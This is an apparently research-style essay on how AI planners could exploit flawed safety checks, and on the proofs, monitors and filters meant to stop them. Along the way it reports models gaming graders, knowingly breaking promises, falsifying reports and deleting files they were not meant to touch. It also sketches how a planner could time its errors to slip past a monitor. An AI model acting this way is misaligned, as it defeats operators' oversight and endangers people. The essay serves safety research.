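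A real planner would know the errors only roughly. It might predict each plan's safety itself, with errors independent of the simulation's, and combine these predictions with the simulation's scores to estimate where the simulation is wrong. If these estimates have a correlation of *r* with the real errors, the same calculation gives *N* = *n*^(2*r*²). The table shows how many plans a blind search must compare to match an informed choice among 1,000.

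| The planner's own predictions | Plans by the formula | Plans by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| As accurate as the simulation | 10,000 | 6,500 |
| With errors half as large | 100,000 | 41,000 |
| Perfect | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

A planner therefore gains most when it predicts the plant's behavior more accurately than the simulation does. If the planner learned chemistry from the same textbooks and plant data used to build the simulation, it may share the simulation's errors, and comparing the two predictions won't reveal them.

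The exponent of 2 holds only when true values and errors have the same spread. The informed planner's advantage grows as the simulation becomes more accurate. When the errors' spread is a third of the true values', an informed planner that picks the plan with the largest error out of ten ends up with about as much error as a blind search through a million plans. Compared with the equal-spread case, the blind planner's average error is nearly seven times smaller, but the informed planner's is only three times smaller. Improving the simulation therefore protects operators better against blind search than against a planner that knows the remaining errors.

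But if the errors have a heavy tail, the advantage mostly disappears. The highest-scoring plan is then usually the one with the largest error, so even a blind search finds it.

Planners also don't usually choose plans purely for their error. The misaligned planner at the reactor aims for high output, and only needs an error large enough to get its schedule past the check. *n*² is also the wrong comparison when the check is pass-or-fail. A planner that has been told which unsafe plans pass needs one attempt, while a random sampler would draw about 100,000 candidates before it hit a false pass, and wouldn't recognize it.

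### What makes a checking model easy to exploit

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 post from FAR AI, considers a main system's ability to exploit a helper, along with its incentive and situational awareness. Here, the planner would count as the main system and the checking model as a helper. The ability to exploit the helper depends partly on computing power, which could range from ordinary runs of the main system to a large cluster. It also depends on whether the main system has only a general idea of how evaluators work, can query the helper, or has the helper's full code and weights.

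Querying a chemical plant simulation gives a planner scores. Reading the code would also let it see that no equation includes water, which is most of what it needs for an explicit comparison. The post warns against relying on secrecy, because human researchers have carried out many attacks on systems whose inner workings they couldn't see. Similarly, a planner that knows chemical engineering could guess, without seeing the code, that a simulation leaves out trace impurities.

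FAR AI gives subjective ratings for several uses of a helper.

| Use of the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI overseer that gives feedback | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Base model that the main system amplifies | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

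In the fourth case, the main system consists of copies of the helper that ask each other questions. The system knows its own weaknesses well but has a reason to avoid questions that would trigger them, so high ability does not necessarily mean high risk.

The check on reactor schedules could belong in either the first row or the last. If the planner is trained on its verdicts, the check works like a reward model, and training partly rewards exploiting it. If operators use it only once, on a finished plan, it is closer to an auditing tool, and the planner has to rely on partial knowledge because it can't learn by trial and error. But FAR AI notes that even an auditing tool comes under some optimization pressure, for example when developers use its results to decide whether to abort a training run. A planner that can resubmit rejected schedules can also learn by trial and error.

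The post also remarks that the "adversary" may in practice be a fairly stupid optimization process, such as the standard algorithm for training neural networks. Such a process can instill a habit that exploits the check even if no planner ever thought about the check.

### How training spreads habits and reward-seeking

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how such habits spread. It uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology in which a trait becomes more common to the extent that it correlates with success. In a toy example, a hidden quality of each action determined the reward, and a separate trait was correlated with that quality but had no effect on the reward. During training, the trait still became more common when the correlation was positive, and it became rarer when the correlation was negative. A trait that no available action displayed could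 not spread.

The policy trained on pass signals picked up its habit of skipping the drying step in the same way. The habit couldn't have started if the policy had never skipped the step in training. This suggests another way to tell a habit from an explicit comparison. If a planner's first false pass uses a gap that no plan in its training used, a habit is unlikely to explain it.

Training can also favor reward-seeking, a strategy more general than a habit, in which the model finds out what the grader rewards. A grader is whatever process scores a model's answers. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, enough diversity lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it starts out very rare.

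For example, suppose training lasts 10,000 rounds, divided equally among the tasks. With ten tasks, a trick that works on only one gets 1,000 rounds of reinforcement. With a thousand tasks, it gets ten. A strategy that works on every task, such as working out what the grader wants, gets 10,000 rounds in both cases. A comment on *Physics of RL* notes that this holds only if what a model learns on one task carries over to others. It adds that reasoning about reward, even if it works badly at first, could also improve faster than other strategies because it might lead a model to discover effective behavior.

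*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help researchers test arguments like the one about diverse training. That argument explains how models might come to represent what their graders prefer, but it doesn't show that they represent graders' errors.

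It does suggest how a planner might learn to look for errors. If developers train it against a single plant simulation with a single gap, it only needs a habit that exploits that gap. To exploit a thousand simulations with different gaps, it would need to find out what each one leaves out. The planner would still have to be able to do this before it submits a plan, and training would have to reward false passes more than safe plans.

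### Do current models act on beliefs about their graders?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an experiment much like the proposed test, but with a grader's preferences instead of a simulation's errors. The experiment tested whether models do what the grader rewards or what users and developers want. When the two agree, a model's behavior can't show which it is following, so the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader and measured whether their behavior changed.

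The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and company leadership that prefers another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party rewards, never how AI models behave, so the copies had no described behavior to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks. If each copy follows the preference that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is seeking reward.

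They first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified the right one. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or (fictional) European law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of the other parties, the result changed comparatively little during training, which suggests that later versions had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

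A second experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed that tool to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

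In one example the researchers picked out, the late version recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out anyway, so it represented the fact that its developers would object. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

The experiment shows that the late version represents what its grader rewards and acts on it, but gives much weaker evidence that it represents the grader's errors. The model learned from documents the researchers supplied that the grader and the leadership disagree. From the leadership's point of view, this disagreement is a kind of error in the grader, but it concerns what the grader rewards, not a false prediction about the world. The result shows that a model will use such information when it has it, but not that the model would have found the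 disagreement by itself.

Models that had learned to cheat on tests were more sensitive to the grader. On one coding-style choice, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that other researchers had trained to cheat shifted by 86 points. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

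The effect of ordinary training may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The difference could come from the amount or variety of training, but a failed replication on one model can't show whether it does.

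### Signs that models represent errors

Højmark and colleagues review some results that come closer to showing that models represent a checker's errors. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Fable 5 with linear probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect particular information in a network. The probes showed that the model represents easily exploited environments differently from ones that are harder to exploit. This difference grew over training. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and it earned less reward.

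An environment is easy to exploit if its grader accepts work that it shouldn't, so a representation of how easy an environment is to exploit is a coarse representation of the grader's errors. A planner with the same ability might distinguish a plant simulation that is easy to exploit from one that is harder, but it would still need information about which schedules exploit the simulation's errors. The probes don't show whether the model has this more detailed information.

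Models also try to get such information. In up to a third of the runs on some of the reward-seeking tests, versions of o3 looked for the grader's code or ran queries aimed at it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. A model that has read the tests can identify what they don't cover, which is the information an explicit comparison requires. But it may only copy the expected answers from them, which doesn't require representing any error in the grader.

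### What cheating rates can show

How often models cheat is weaker evidence of what they represent. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that covers 20 models on 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 had a measured rate of 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

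Cheating in these tests includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files and deleted a large file that another team was still using. It could have done so because it knew the scorer measured only free space, because a similar shortcut had worked in training, or because it didn't notice that the file was in use. The deletion adds the same amount to the cheating rate in all three cases, so the rate doesn't show that the agent represents either the scorer's preferences or the scorer's errors.

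A low cheating rate doesn't show that a model fails to represent the scorer's errors, either. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, and it is one of the strongest public models. It may well be able to find the scorer's errors and leave them alone, as a knowing planner with a safe aim would. Differences in cheating among current models therefore seem to depend heavily on how developers have trained them to behave, not just on how capable they are.

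Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The models cheated 33.0 percent of the time with the ordinary prompt and 8.5 percent of the time with the strictest one, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The drop shows that information about what the user or evaluator wants affects behavior. A missing instruction can't explain the cheating that remained, because the strictest prompt made the user's objection clear. But these results aren't evidence about the evaluator's errors, because many of the models had looked up the right answer, and a scorer that accepts a right answer has made no false prediction.

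### From graders to formal world models

None of these experiments used a checking model that predicts physical outcomes, and applying their results to such a model is a large extrapolation. A grader has something like preferences, which an AI model can learn from a sentence such as "the grader rewards passing tests", but a plant simulation has none. The safety specification states what is acceptable, and knowing that the pressure must stay below 10 bar doesn't tell a planner where the simulation gets the pressure wrong. To know that, the planner needs to predict the real reactor's behavior more accurately than the simulation does, at least for some schedules.

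Many ways of getting a higher score from a grader also have no equivalent in a formal check. A confident tone may raise the score a language model gives an essay, but a simulation receives only feed rates, temperatures and valve settings. Agents that read or alter a scorer's files exploit weak security, and developers can stop them by isolating the scorer. But an isolated simulation will still miss the side reaction with water.

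In other respects, a formal model may be easier to exploit. Its equations list every variable it uses, so a planner that can read them can look for missing variables. Engineers can do the same, which is one reason to prefer such models. A learned world model has no such list, so a planner would have to infer the model's weak points from its training data, its mistakes or experience with similar models.

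Current AI models can read code, and many know a good deal of chemistry, so they could probably find some textbook-level omissions in a plant simulation if asked. The results for o3 are a reason to think they might also use such an omission to get a plan approved.

Engineers could find out by combining the two experiments. They would train two copies of a planner on different sets of documents about the check. One set would say that the simulation ignores water, and the other that it ignores deposits on the cooling coils. Both would say that the plant rewards output. Each copy would then write a few hundred first schedules, and the engineers would count how many skip the drying step and how many skip the coil cleaning. This would test whether a planner uses information about the simulation's errors. A second version would replace the documents with the simulation's code, to test whether the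 planner can also find the errors itself.

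## Guarantees that cover every plan and many possible worlds

A planner can exploit a check only if some unsafe plan passes it. A strong enough proof would rule out such plans, so it wouldn't matter whether the planner searched for one or already knew where to look. Dalrymple and colleagues aim for this kind of guarantee, and their definition lets engineers use a set of world models instead of one.

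### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose the engineers replace their simulation of the reactor with a set of simulations. Some assume dry feed and others damp feed, some assume clean cooling coils and others dirty ones, and the reaction rates vary over a range. A schedule passes only if the verifier proves that the pressure stays below 10 bar in every simulation. The argument for its safety has three premises:

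1. At least one simulation in the set predicts the real reactor correctly.
2. The proof covers this schedule in every simulation in the set.
3. A pressure below 10 bar really is safe.

If all three are true, the schedule is safe. More generally, if φ(π, *m*) is at least 0.9999 for every model *m* in the set, and one of those models matches the real world, then it is at least 0.9999 in the real world too. This holds regardless of how many schedules the planner compared, its goals or its knowledge. Even a planner that read the code of every simulation and searched for a year would not find a false pass.

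The first premise can be a little weaker, requiring only that at least one simulation predict a pressure at least as high as the one the schedule produces. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend overestimating effects in this way where feasible.

Good average accuracy gives no such protection. If a simulation's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, it underestimates the peak by more than 0.5 bar for only about one schedule in 160. A safety margin of 0.5 bar therefore covers nearly every schedule, but when the planner in the earlier example picked the best of a million, the simulation underestimated the chosen peak by 0.69 bar on average. If the engineers could prove the error never exceeds 0.5 bar for any schedule, the same margin would be enough against every planner.

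A set built from data contains the truth only with some probability, which may apply to each plan separately or to all plans at once. Suppose each schedule has its own range of possible peaks, with a 99.99 percent chance of containing the real one. If the errors are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 10,000 schedules falls outside its range, and the planner may well choose that one. But if a single set of simulations has a 99.99 percent chance of containing the real reactor, that probability covers all 10,000 schedules together, and searching through more schedules doesn't lower it.

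### How each effect defeats the first premise

If the proof and the specification are right, a plan can wrongly pass only if every simulation in the set predicts a better outcome than the plan would actually have. Either Goodhart effect can cause this.

A regressional effect can occur if the set is too narrow. The engineers might estimate a reaction rate from last year's data and include only rates within two standard errors of the estimate. If the real rate lies outside that range, every simulation overestimates how well some schedules will work, and selecting for good predictions favors those schedules.

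The earlier feed example shows an extremal effect. The real harm is *x* + 0.001*x*³, and engineers have tested only increases of up to 10 percent. Straight lines with slopes between 1 and 1.1 cover everything they could have measured. But if the set contains only those lines, the highest predicted peak at double the normal feed is 9.1 bar, while the real peak is 19 bar. Adding curves with a cubic term of up to 0.002*x*³ would include the real reactor in the set. The check would then reject increases above about 42 percent, although increases of up to 52 percent are safe, so the extra protection would reduce output somewhat.

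A causal Goodhart effect occurs if every model in the set has learned from the plant's logs that a silent alarm means no leak. The set needs at least one model in which the alarm reports leaks but has no effect on them. Models trained for a different purpose can easily lack the information needed for safety. Wang and colleagues note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

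An adversarial planner looks for something that every simulation in the set leaves out, such as water in the feed. It might also change the plant so that no simulation in the set describes it any more, for example by adding a chemical that none of them includes. The set therefore has to cover both the plant's present condition and everything a plan could do to the plant.

### Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty

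Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. For Bayesian uncertainty, the model gives each possibility a probability and updates it as data come in. Uncertainty is Knightian when nobody has a sound basis for assigning probabilities, and in that case the model only lists the possibilities.

Plant data can support probabilities for a reaction rate but may not show how likely a tired worker is to open the wrong valve. When the data don't show this, the model can include both the mistake and the correct action without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to prove that the schedule is safe either way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behavior this way in general, because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and interpretable.

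Averaging risk over the simulations and checking the worst case can give opposite verdicts. Suppose a schedule is perfectly safe in every simulation except one, in which the vessel always bursts. If that simulation has a probability of 1 in 20,000, the average risk is 0.00005, which meets the reactor's limit of 0.0001, but a worst-case check rejects the schedule. The Bayesian average can also stay reliable when a planner selects the schedule, as the correction for the optimizer's curse does, but only if the probabilities are right. The worst-case check doesn't depend on those probabilities, as long as the dangerous possibility is among the simulations.

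The most extreme option on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models requires the specification to hold in every possible world. The first premise then can't fail, but hardly any reactor schedule could pass, because the vessel has a crack in some possible world. A less extreme option is to derive the models from well-tested physics and have the specification require the system to stay in conditions where that physics is known to be accurate. This addresses extremal effects directly. But even perfect physics would leave gaps, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on facts about human cells.

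Average accuracy can still slip back into such an argument. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps. A plan that is provably safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*

With 24 hourly steps and an ε of 0.0001, this is 0.9976. Reaching 0.9999 requires an ε of about four in a million. When a planner has selected the plan, ε must bound the error on that particular plan, which an error rate measured on ordinary schedules doesn't do.

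### A bound that holds for every action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) combines probabilities with a worst case. It considers several theories about the world, one of which is correct. Most of the theories can underestimate a danger if the correct one is in the minority. But the highest estimate of the danger is always at least as high as the correct theory's.

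Some theories are too implausible to deserve a veto, so Bengio and colleagues limit the committee. They rank the theories by their probability given the data so far. A theory stays if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the real risk of harm never exceeds the committee's most pessimistic estimate, for any action at any time.

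The proof relies on the fact that the true theory's probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value. As long as it stays above that level, it also stays above α. That is enough to keep the true theory on the committee, because the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1.

The bound therefore covers all actions at once, regardless of how the planner chooses among them. It is just as strong for the best of a million candidates as for a single one, and a planner with access to the true theory gains no advantage. In Bengio and colleagues' setup, a theory must also describe how the actions in the data were chosen, so the true theory has to predict the planner's choices as well as their effects. The same reasoning should work for theories that only predict what follows from a given action, because the evidence favors the true theory on average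 whichever action the planner takes.

The bound depends on the true theory having some prior probability. If no theory on the list includes water, the bound doesn't apply to the reactor. A low prior is also a problem, because α has to shrink with it, which makes the committee larger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" with a similar Bayesian design, favors simpler theories among those that fit the data. A theory without water is simpler than one with it and fits the dry days equally well, so the true theory would start with a lower prior.

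The method offers some protection against causal Goodhart effects. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts harm with one that predicts what a recording system reports as harm. The two agree while the recorder works, so data can't distinguish them, and with a small enough α both stay on the committee. In the gas alarm example, one theory would take a silent alarm to mean there is no danger. The other would treat the alarm as only a report of leaks and predict that leaks will continue after a plan disconnects it, so its estimate would block the plan.

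Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. The agent is rewarded for high payouts, so its goal conflicts with safety. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 99 percent guarantee requires an α below about one in 100,000. When α was close to zero, the check rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, the check performed much like an ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

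With a large α, the check usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion. It still overestimated the risk of most actions because it was too cautious about the less dangerous ones. Engineers who only counted how often the estimate was high enough would have missed that the check failed on the actions that mattered most.

An exact calculation is also infeasible for realistic problems, so Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate it with neural networks. They list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the network's estimates. The theorem covers uncertainty about the world but not errors in the network that computes the bound, so those errors could reintroduce all four Goodhart effects.

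### How much do the models have to cover?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that caution can make up for a weak model. Suppose an AI writes software, and a check is supposed to block code with hidden security flaws. If the models don't distinguish flawed code from safe code, the worst case is the same for both, so the check has to block all code. Letting the safe code through may require models that describe code nearly as well as the AI understands it. The critics also expect proofs to become harder as the models become more detailed.

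Defenders reply that a narrow specification needs only a narrow model. Cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting what its users will do. Engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a certain strength without modeling the climate. Proving that an AI never tampers with a particular sensor, or never copies itself to another computer, might likewise require modeling only a small part of the world.

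The critics answer that a single variable can depend on almost anything. The reactor's pressure depends on water in the feed, which depends on the supplier's tanks and perhaps the weather. But the engineers don't have to predict the weather if they require the schedule to be safe for any water content from 0 to 2 percent, measure the feed, and reject anything wetter. This works because the unknown is a single number with known limits. Hidden flaws in code have no such limits, although a proof can still establish some properties from the code itself, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory.

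A large set of models doesn't necessarily block every plan either. Defenders point out that models can agree about what matters even when they disagree about details. Any particular layout is very unlikely for an unknown building, but nearly every plausible layout has a door. Similarly, a thousand simulations of a cautious schedule might each predict a different temperature curve, but all predict a peak pressure under 9 bar.

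Existing proofs mostly cover designs rather than physical results. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check part of its landing electronics for every legal input. The proof didn't cover the descent through the atmosphere, or even the possibility of a defective transistor in the same computer.

Guarantees are harder still in biology, where Dalrymple and colleagues suggest bounding the risk that a given DNA sequence has harmful uses. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single minimal cell, with about two billion atoms, covered 20 minutes of the cell's life, and a human body has roughly 36 trillion cells. A proof might not need to track every atom, but it would need a simpler model that never underestimates the harm, which is difficult to establish for a sequence unlike any known pathogen. A reactor is a much better candidate for such a proof,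 because engineers know most of its physics and can measure the rest.

### Stopping when a prediction fails

Defenders use chess to argue that even an imperfect learned model can support a useful guarantee. Suppose developers want to be sure that nobody can beat their chess program in fewer than 30 moves. Testing it against people only covers strategies those people think of. The developers could instead train a network to predict the rules of chess, measure how often it is wrong, and prove that no opponent can win in fewer than 30 moves under those rules. The rules are far simpler than good play, so the network should be much easier to get right than the chess program.

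The argument's defenders concede that the chess program might exploit the network's remaining errors. The measured error rate is also an average, so it can be low even if the network has missed *en passant*, a rare kind of pawn capture. An opponent could then win with that capture despite the proof. The defenders therefore add monitoring, in which the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode as soon as observations contradict the model. In chess, monitoring would detect the missed capture when it occurred, which is soon enough unless the capture is checkmate.

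At the reactor, the monitor could compare the measured pressure with the prediction and start emergency cooling when they differ by 0.3 bar. How well this works depends on the Goodhart effect.

Regressional errors are usually moderate. The best of a million schedules actually peaked at 9.71 bar on average, so the monitor would usually react while the pressure was still safe. But with errors of 0.2 bar on ordinary schedules, the monitor would also interrupt about 13 percent of them.

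The monitor catches an extremal error if the error grows slowly. If a schedule raises the feed gradually, the gap reaches 0.3 bar at about 31 percent extra feed, when the real pressure is only 8.6 bar. A sudden change of regime may give no warning. For example, a reaction that takes over at 240 °C could raise the pressure faster than the emergency cooling can lower it.

The monitor detects no error when the gas alarm is disconnected, because the model correctly predicts that the alarm will be silent. Only a separate leak detector could reveal the model's causal error, and only if the plan doesn't tamper with it.

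A planner that takes the monitor into account can choose a plan whose error shows up too late. For example, it might keep the damp feed in a separate tank and add all of it at the end, so that every measurement matches the prediction until the side reaction starts. Limiting how much feed the control system can add at once is safer against such a planner.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving the system for only a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. Verifying one hour of operation is easier than verifying a whole day, and each new check starts from fresh measurements. In their example of a self-driving car, the backup system relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings than the main one. An emergency system that only floods the reactor with coolant could rely on far fewer assumptions than a production schedule does.

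### Safety filters for robots

Robotics researchers have built filters that become stricter when a learned world model is unreliable. The filters check the actions that a robot's main controller proposes and replace any that could lead to failure.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, treat very uncertain predictions as failures. In one of their examples, a world model has no data on a car entering a certain dangerous area, and when the imagined car drives into it, the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. The final image looks ordinary, so the filter has to evaluate the step that led to it. The method trains several predictors and measures how much they disagree about each step.

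Seo and colleagues use a statistical method to set the limit on disagreement so that most familiar steps are guaranteed to stay below it. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect an unfamiliar danger. In tests that included a robot arm pulling blocks from a Jenga tower, the filter detected potential failures early and steered the robot toward safe, familiar actions.

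In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) come closer to a worst-case check. At each step, their filter compares the state the model predicted with the state it infers from the cameras. It uses recent errors to estimate how far off the next prediction might be, then searches all states within that distance for the least safe one. If that state is too dangerous, a backup controller takes over. The set of states searched grows, up to a fixed maximum size, when the model has been wrong and shrinks when it has been right.

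Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a simulated car that entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Seo and colleagues' method missed the change and the car crashed, because the method's predictors all gave similar, wrong predictions. Cao and Bansal call this being "confidently wrong". Their filter detected the growing prediction errors and turned the car away from the obstacle.

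In a simulated task in which a robot arm had to move a globe without knocking over a vase, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When they disturbed the model, their filter had the highest success rate, but Seo and colleagues' filter had fewer failures. Seo and colleagues' filter often left the task unfinished because it kept treating the situation as unfamiliar. On a real robot throwing a tomato into a trash can, with delayed camera images, Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best competing method.

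Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee, but they prove a limit on how often the real error falls outside the set they search. With the settings from the vase experiment, this limit approaches 30 percent of time steps in a long run and holds with 95 percent probability. The first premise of the worst-case argument can therefore fail often without contradicting the theorem, and the failures could all occur at the most dangerous moments. The theorem also requires new runs to resemble those used for calibration, and they may not once the filter starts changing the robot's behavior.

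### Testing a plan on goals the planner never saw

The forum post *Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes a way to test a plan before carrying it out, modeled on held-out data in machine learning. People describe what they want in more ways than necessary, give the planner some of the descriptions and keep the rest for validation. For example, an AI might receive only the goal of putting hot coffee on someone's desk within five minutes. The operators would check whether its plan makes loud noises, changes the number of people in the house or uses the kettle in the kitchen. If the plan fails a check, something is wrong with the goal the AI received.

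The test mainly helps check the third premise, that the specification is right. At the reactor, the operators could give the planner the pressure limit but withhold a limit on toxic gas, and the test would catch a schedule that vents gas over the town. But if the same simulation predicts both pressure and toxic gas and leaves out the side reaction with water, every prediction for a damp-feed schedule may look normal. The test can detect errors in the world model, as a second model with independent errors can, only if the hidden criteria draw on another source of information.

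The post acknowledges that operators who keep rewriting the goal until a plan passes will end up optimizing for the hidden criteria as well, and that a clever planner that knows about the test will treat it as an obstacle. It suggests addressing this by giving an AI the goal "pursue this task if the task is correctly specified, otherwise shut down". The AI would run the validation test itself and treat the result as a fact to discover, like a patient who wants an accurate medical test. According to the post, the whole scheme depends on the assumption that the part of the AI that writes the plan does not know a test will follow.

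One commenter objected that a patient wants an accurate result because it helps the patient's own goals, whereas an AI would value the result in the same way only if it already cared about what people really want. Another warned that some hidden criteria may only describe what people expect a solution to look like. For example, a criterion requiring the kettle in the kitchen would reject a plan to buy coffee next door, even if the person at the desk would be just as happy with it.
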